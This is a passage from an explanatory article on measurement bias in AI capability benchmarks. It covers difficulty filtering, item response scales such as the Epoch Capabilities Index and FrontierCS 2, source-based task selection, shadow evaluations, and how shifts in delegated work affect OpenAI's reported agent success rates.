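The number of easy tasks that survive the filter also varies by chance, and about 22% of the time it is two or fewer. The later model's weighted score would be about 61% with exactly two easy tasks and about 73% with six. Builders could prevent this error by publishing the number of easy, middle and hard tasks in the pool, so that evaluators could fix the groups' total weights at 40, 30 and 30.

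Estimating the weights takes more runs, because the model failed every surviving task in the filter run. Three new runs per task are too few. If the model fails an easy task 10% of the time, it would pass all three runs 73% of the time, and the estimated failure rate would then be zero, implying that the task could never have survived the filter. An unbiased method is to run the filter model on each surviving task until it fails again and use the number of runs as the weight. The easy task would take ten runs on average, which is its correct weight. In the example, this method would take about 100 runs in total, as many as the original filter, though the weights of individual tasks would be very noisy.

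Weighting can't correct for tasks that the filter model always solves, because the filter removes all of them. Suppose the pool also contained 20 such tasks. The weighted score would still be 68%. Without any information about the extra 20 tasks, the later model's true score on all 120 could be anywhere from about 57%, if it solved none of them, to about 73%, if it solved them all.

Stricter filters create nearly the same problem. If builders drop a task whenever any of three runs succeeds, an easy task has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving, and the suite will usually contain none. If they drop a task only when all three runs succeed, about 11 easy tasks survive, with a weight of 3.7 each. Reweighting therefore works much better after a lenient filter. It can't correct for selection that happened while people were writing the tasks, because nobody knows what chance an unwritten task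 had of being included.

### Putting different suites on one scale

Item response models estimate ability separately from test difficulty, so they can compare AI models that were tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, and now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam and three of the adversarially filtered language benchmarks, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI.

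Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero. On a four-option test, a score of 62.5% becomes 50%. It also corrects for known errors in the benchmarks. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers, so a perfect model could score only 57%. Epoch AI therefore rescales a score of 40% to 70%. It then takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across different settings, and drops models with fewer than four scores. Finally, it finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

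The method depends on models that took more than one suite. Suppose models A and B take an easy suite, models B and C take a hard one, and both suites have a slope of 1. On the easy suite A scores 50% and B scores 88%, which puts B two log-odds units above A. On the hard suite B scores 50% and C scores 88%, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though they never took the same suite.

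Filtering the hard suite against B can distort this comparison. B might score 27% there instead of 50%, which would make C appear to be three units above B and five above A. Testing many models on both suites reduces this error, as long as most of them aren't related to the filter model.

In the 100-task example, an item response model can correct much of the filter's effect. The filter raises the jump from 14 to 19 percentage points, an increase of about a third. If each task's difficulty is known from the current model's success rate, and a single number in log-odds describes the later model's improvement, the best estimate of that number is 1.05 on the full pool and 1.17 on the survivors, a difference of 11%. This difference remains because the later model improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones, while the item response model assumes the same improvement on every task.

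The correction fails when models have different strengths. The rival company's model from the earlier example ties with the filter model on the full pool, but on the surviving tasks it scores 44% and the filter model scores 30%. The same calculation would place the rival 0.9 units ahead, a gap nearly as large as the later model's real improvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that describing a model by a single number is an oversimplification, and that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks without improving them in general.

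A common scale also lets evaluators replace a solved suite with a harder one without breaking the trend. In simulated data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But the measured pace still depends on the choice of benchmarks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two periods also differ, so the benchmarks may explain only part of the difference.

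### Scoring individual tasks in FrontierCS 2

FrontierCS 2 applies an item response model to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Mang and colleagues fit it to 624 runs, one for each combination of 13 agents and 48 tasks:

1. For each run, they record the metrics, such as speed or accuracy, on which the agent beat the original authors' code. Metrics that every run beats or misses together count as one group, which leaves 115 groups.
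2. They measure how far the run's overall score lies above or below that of the authors' code, in units that reflect how much scores on the task vary.
3. They give each agent a strength θ, each group of metrics a difficulty β, and each run an effect u for how much better or worse it went than the agent's strength would predict. The chance of beating a group is σ(θ + u − β), where σ is the logistic function.
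4. They add a prior, a starting assumption that pulls the difficulty of each group towards the other evidence about its task. Without this, a group that no agent ever beat would appear infinitely hard.
5. They find the strengths and difficulties that are most probable given all the runs and the prior.
6. They set the weakest reference agent, Kimi K2.7, to zero and count ten points per log-odds unit.
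7. They repeat the fit on 500 random resamples of the tasks to see how much the result depends on which tasks they included.

This method extracts information even from tasks that are too hard for every agent. On a third of the tasks, every agent failed in every run, so those tasks can't affect the ranking by pass rate. The item response model can still use them to compare agents, because one agent may beat three metrics out of four while another beats none.

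The fit also shows that a single run is weak evidence of an agent's strength, because the run effect has a standard deviation of 20 points. For an agent whose strength equals a group's difficulty, a run one standard deviation better than usual raises the chance of success from 50% to nearly 90%, and a run one standard deviation worse lowers it to just over 10%. Since each agent attempted each task only once, the fit can't separate luck from a real mismatch between the agent and the task. The resulting intervals are so wide that they distinguish only agents far apart on the scale.

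### Choosing tasks by source

Builders can avoid some of these corrections by choosing tasks by source instead of difficulty. FrontierCS 2 takes its tasks from published computer science papers, and Mang and colleagues describe no filter based on difficulty or on agents' results. Most agents passed one task, speeding up private database lookups, so the suite isn't limited to tasks that agents fail. The 16 tasks that no agent passed were therefore probably not selected because models failed them.

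Other kinds of selection may still have affected the suite. Mang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the papers, or which tasks to publish and which to keep in a private set of more than 100. The public tasks make up less than a third of the total, so a correlation of 0.1 between a task's difficulty and its publication would shift the average difficulty of the public tasks by about 0.15 standard deviations. Running the same agents on the private set would show whether the two sets differ in difficulty.

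The scoring rule also makes the suite hard. In one task, on speeding up video generation, an agent's code must take at most 96% of the time that the authors' code takes, while three measures of image quality stay within narrow bands. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and, on average, closer to the output of the exact method, but it failed because image quality fell short on two clips. The authors' code would also fail, because passing requires taking at least 4% less time than that code does. The best agent's pass rate of 58% therefore doesn't imply that people would score 100%.

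Published papers are also a selective record of human work. A paper describes the idea that succeeded, often after months of failed attempts, while an agent has five hours to find an idea of its own. Taking tasks from papers therefore works like an expert-success filter, because a human has already succeeded at every task.

Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) also started from published results when they built *AIRS-Bench*, but they tried to preserve the difficulty of the candidate pool when they shortened it. They built about 100 machine learning tasks from public leaderboards and tested 14 agents on them. To reduce computing costs, they then searched for 20 tasks that would keep each agent's average score, the ranking of the agents and the mix of subjects close to those of the full pool. They divided the pool into four difficulty bands and tried three search methods and four ways of dividing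 the 20 places among the bands. The best selection had 4 easy, 7 medium, 5 hard and 4 expert tasks. Each agent's average on it was within 0.02 of its average on the full pool, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result.

Unlike a difficulty filter, choosing a subset of tasks to match agents' average scores on the full set makes the covariance between a task's score and its selection close to zero, but only for the agents that the builders tested. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 tasks from 100, so a computer search can find one that matches 14 agents' averages very closely partly by luck. The 14 agents also used only six language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and a much stronger model may succeed on a different mix of tasks. Builders could test this by choosing the tasks with some of the agents and checking the match on the others.

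A separate problem is that a suite that takes its human scores from papers depends on how well its builders searched the literature. In *AIRS-Bench*, agents beat the result listed as the best published on 4 of the 20 tasks, counting a task if any of at least ten runs by any agent succeeded. One of the four is WinoGrande, where an agent scored 0.88 against a listed best of 0.85. UNICORN had earlier scored 91.2%, though possibly on a different set of test questions. If the two results are comparable, the agent didn't beat the best human-designed system, and the count falls to three.

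*ResearchGym*, by contrast, did select for one kind of difficulty. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose its five papers by hand and excluded some whose method improved on earlier ones by only a point or two. This was reasonable, because chance could easily produce so small a difference, but the rule favours problems on which people made large improvements. Suppose existing methods score 80 and an agent can only match them. The agent's normalised score is 0.99 if the paper's method scored 81, but 0.89 if it scored 90. Removing papers with small improvements therefore widens the measured gap between the agent and the human researchers.

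All the source papers had also received awards or special recognition at major conferences, so the agent was competing with some of the year's most successful research. An agent running on GPT-5 improved on the existing methods in only 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also outperformed the paper's own method. Five tasks with three runs each are too few to tell whether such successes are rare or fairly common.

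### Shadow evaluations

A published paper can enter a model's training data, and an agent with internet access may be able to look it up. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", which avoid both problems by using unpublished work. The researchers chose two unfinished or unreleased AI papers and asked each paper's authors to write down their main research questions. They then gave the questions to agents, which had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

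The method needs no automatic grader, so it can include questions that other suites exclude because no program can grade the answers. Its reviewers have also spent months on the same question. The researchers spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs, which helped explain the rejections. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

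Such detailed work limits the number of papers. An agent whose papers reviewers accepted half the time would still have two out of two rejected in a quarter of trials. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. It would help to mix anonymous papers by people and agents, but other experts would have to review them because authors would recognise their own work. The questions also came from projects that people had carried through to a paper, which again leaves out abandoned research.

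### Success rates on real laboratory work

Laboratories can also skip the benchmark and measure how often agents succeed at the work researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. This approach avoids selection by benchmark builders, but the tasks are still filtered because researchers choose which ones to delegate.

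The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. If researchers delegated only monitoring and writing serving code, raising the share of monitoring tasks from zero to 39% would lift the average success rate from 25% to 46%, even if the agents did not improve at either.

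The mix of work did change in roughly this direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that most agent use in January went to research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, had grown notably. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI compares tasks of similar length, which removes some of this effect, but three hours of monitoring a run and three hours of writing serving code still fall in the same group.

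Delegation can also hide progress. Suppose researchers in the 100-task example delegate only the easy tasks to the current model, which solves 90% of them. They trust the later model with the middle tasks too, and it solves 84% of everything they delegate. The success rate falls by 6 points even though the later model is better at every kind of task. According to the September report, researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. They were also running more agents at once, which may encourage them to try tasks less likely to succeed. The true improvement could therefore be smaller or larger than the published one.

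In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI added another filter by leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Work with a clear result, such as a program that runs, is more likely to pass this filter than a judgement about which experiment to try next. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, so a success rate that includes such tasks measures the researcher and agent together.

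OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of a changed mix of tasks by applying October's success rates to March's mix. It would need the number of tasks and the success rate for each kind of work in both months. This method would still miss changes within each kind, such as researchers handing over harder monitoring jobs. For a stronger test, OpenAI could save a random sample of March's tasks, with the code as it stood at the time, and give them to October's agents. To cover the work that researchers keep for themselves, it would have to choose tasks at random before anyone decided whether to delegate them. Researchers would then lose time supervising agents on tasks they expected the agents to fail.
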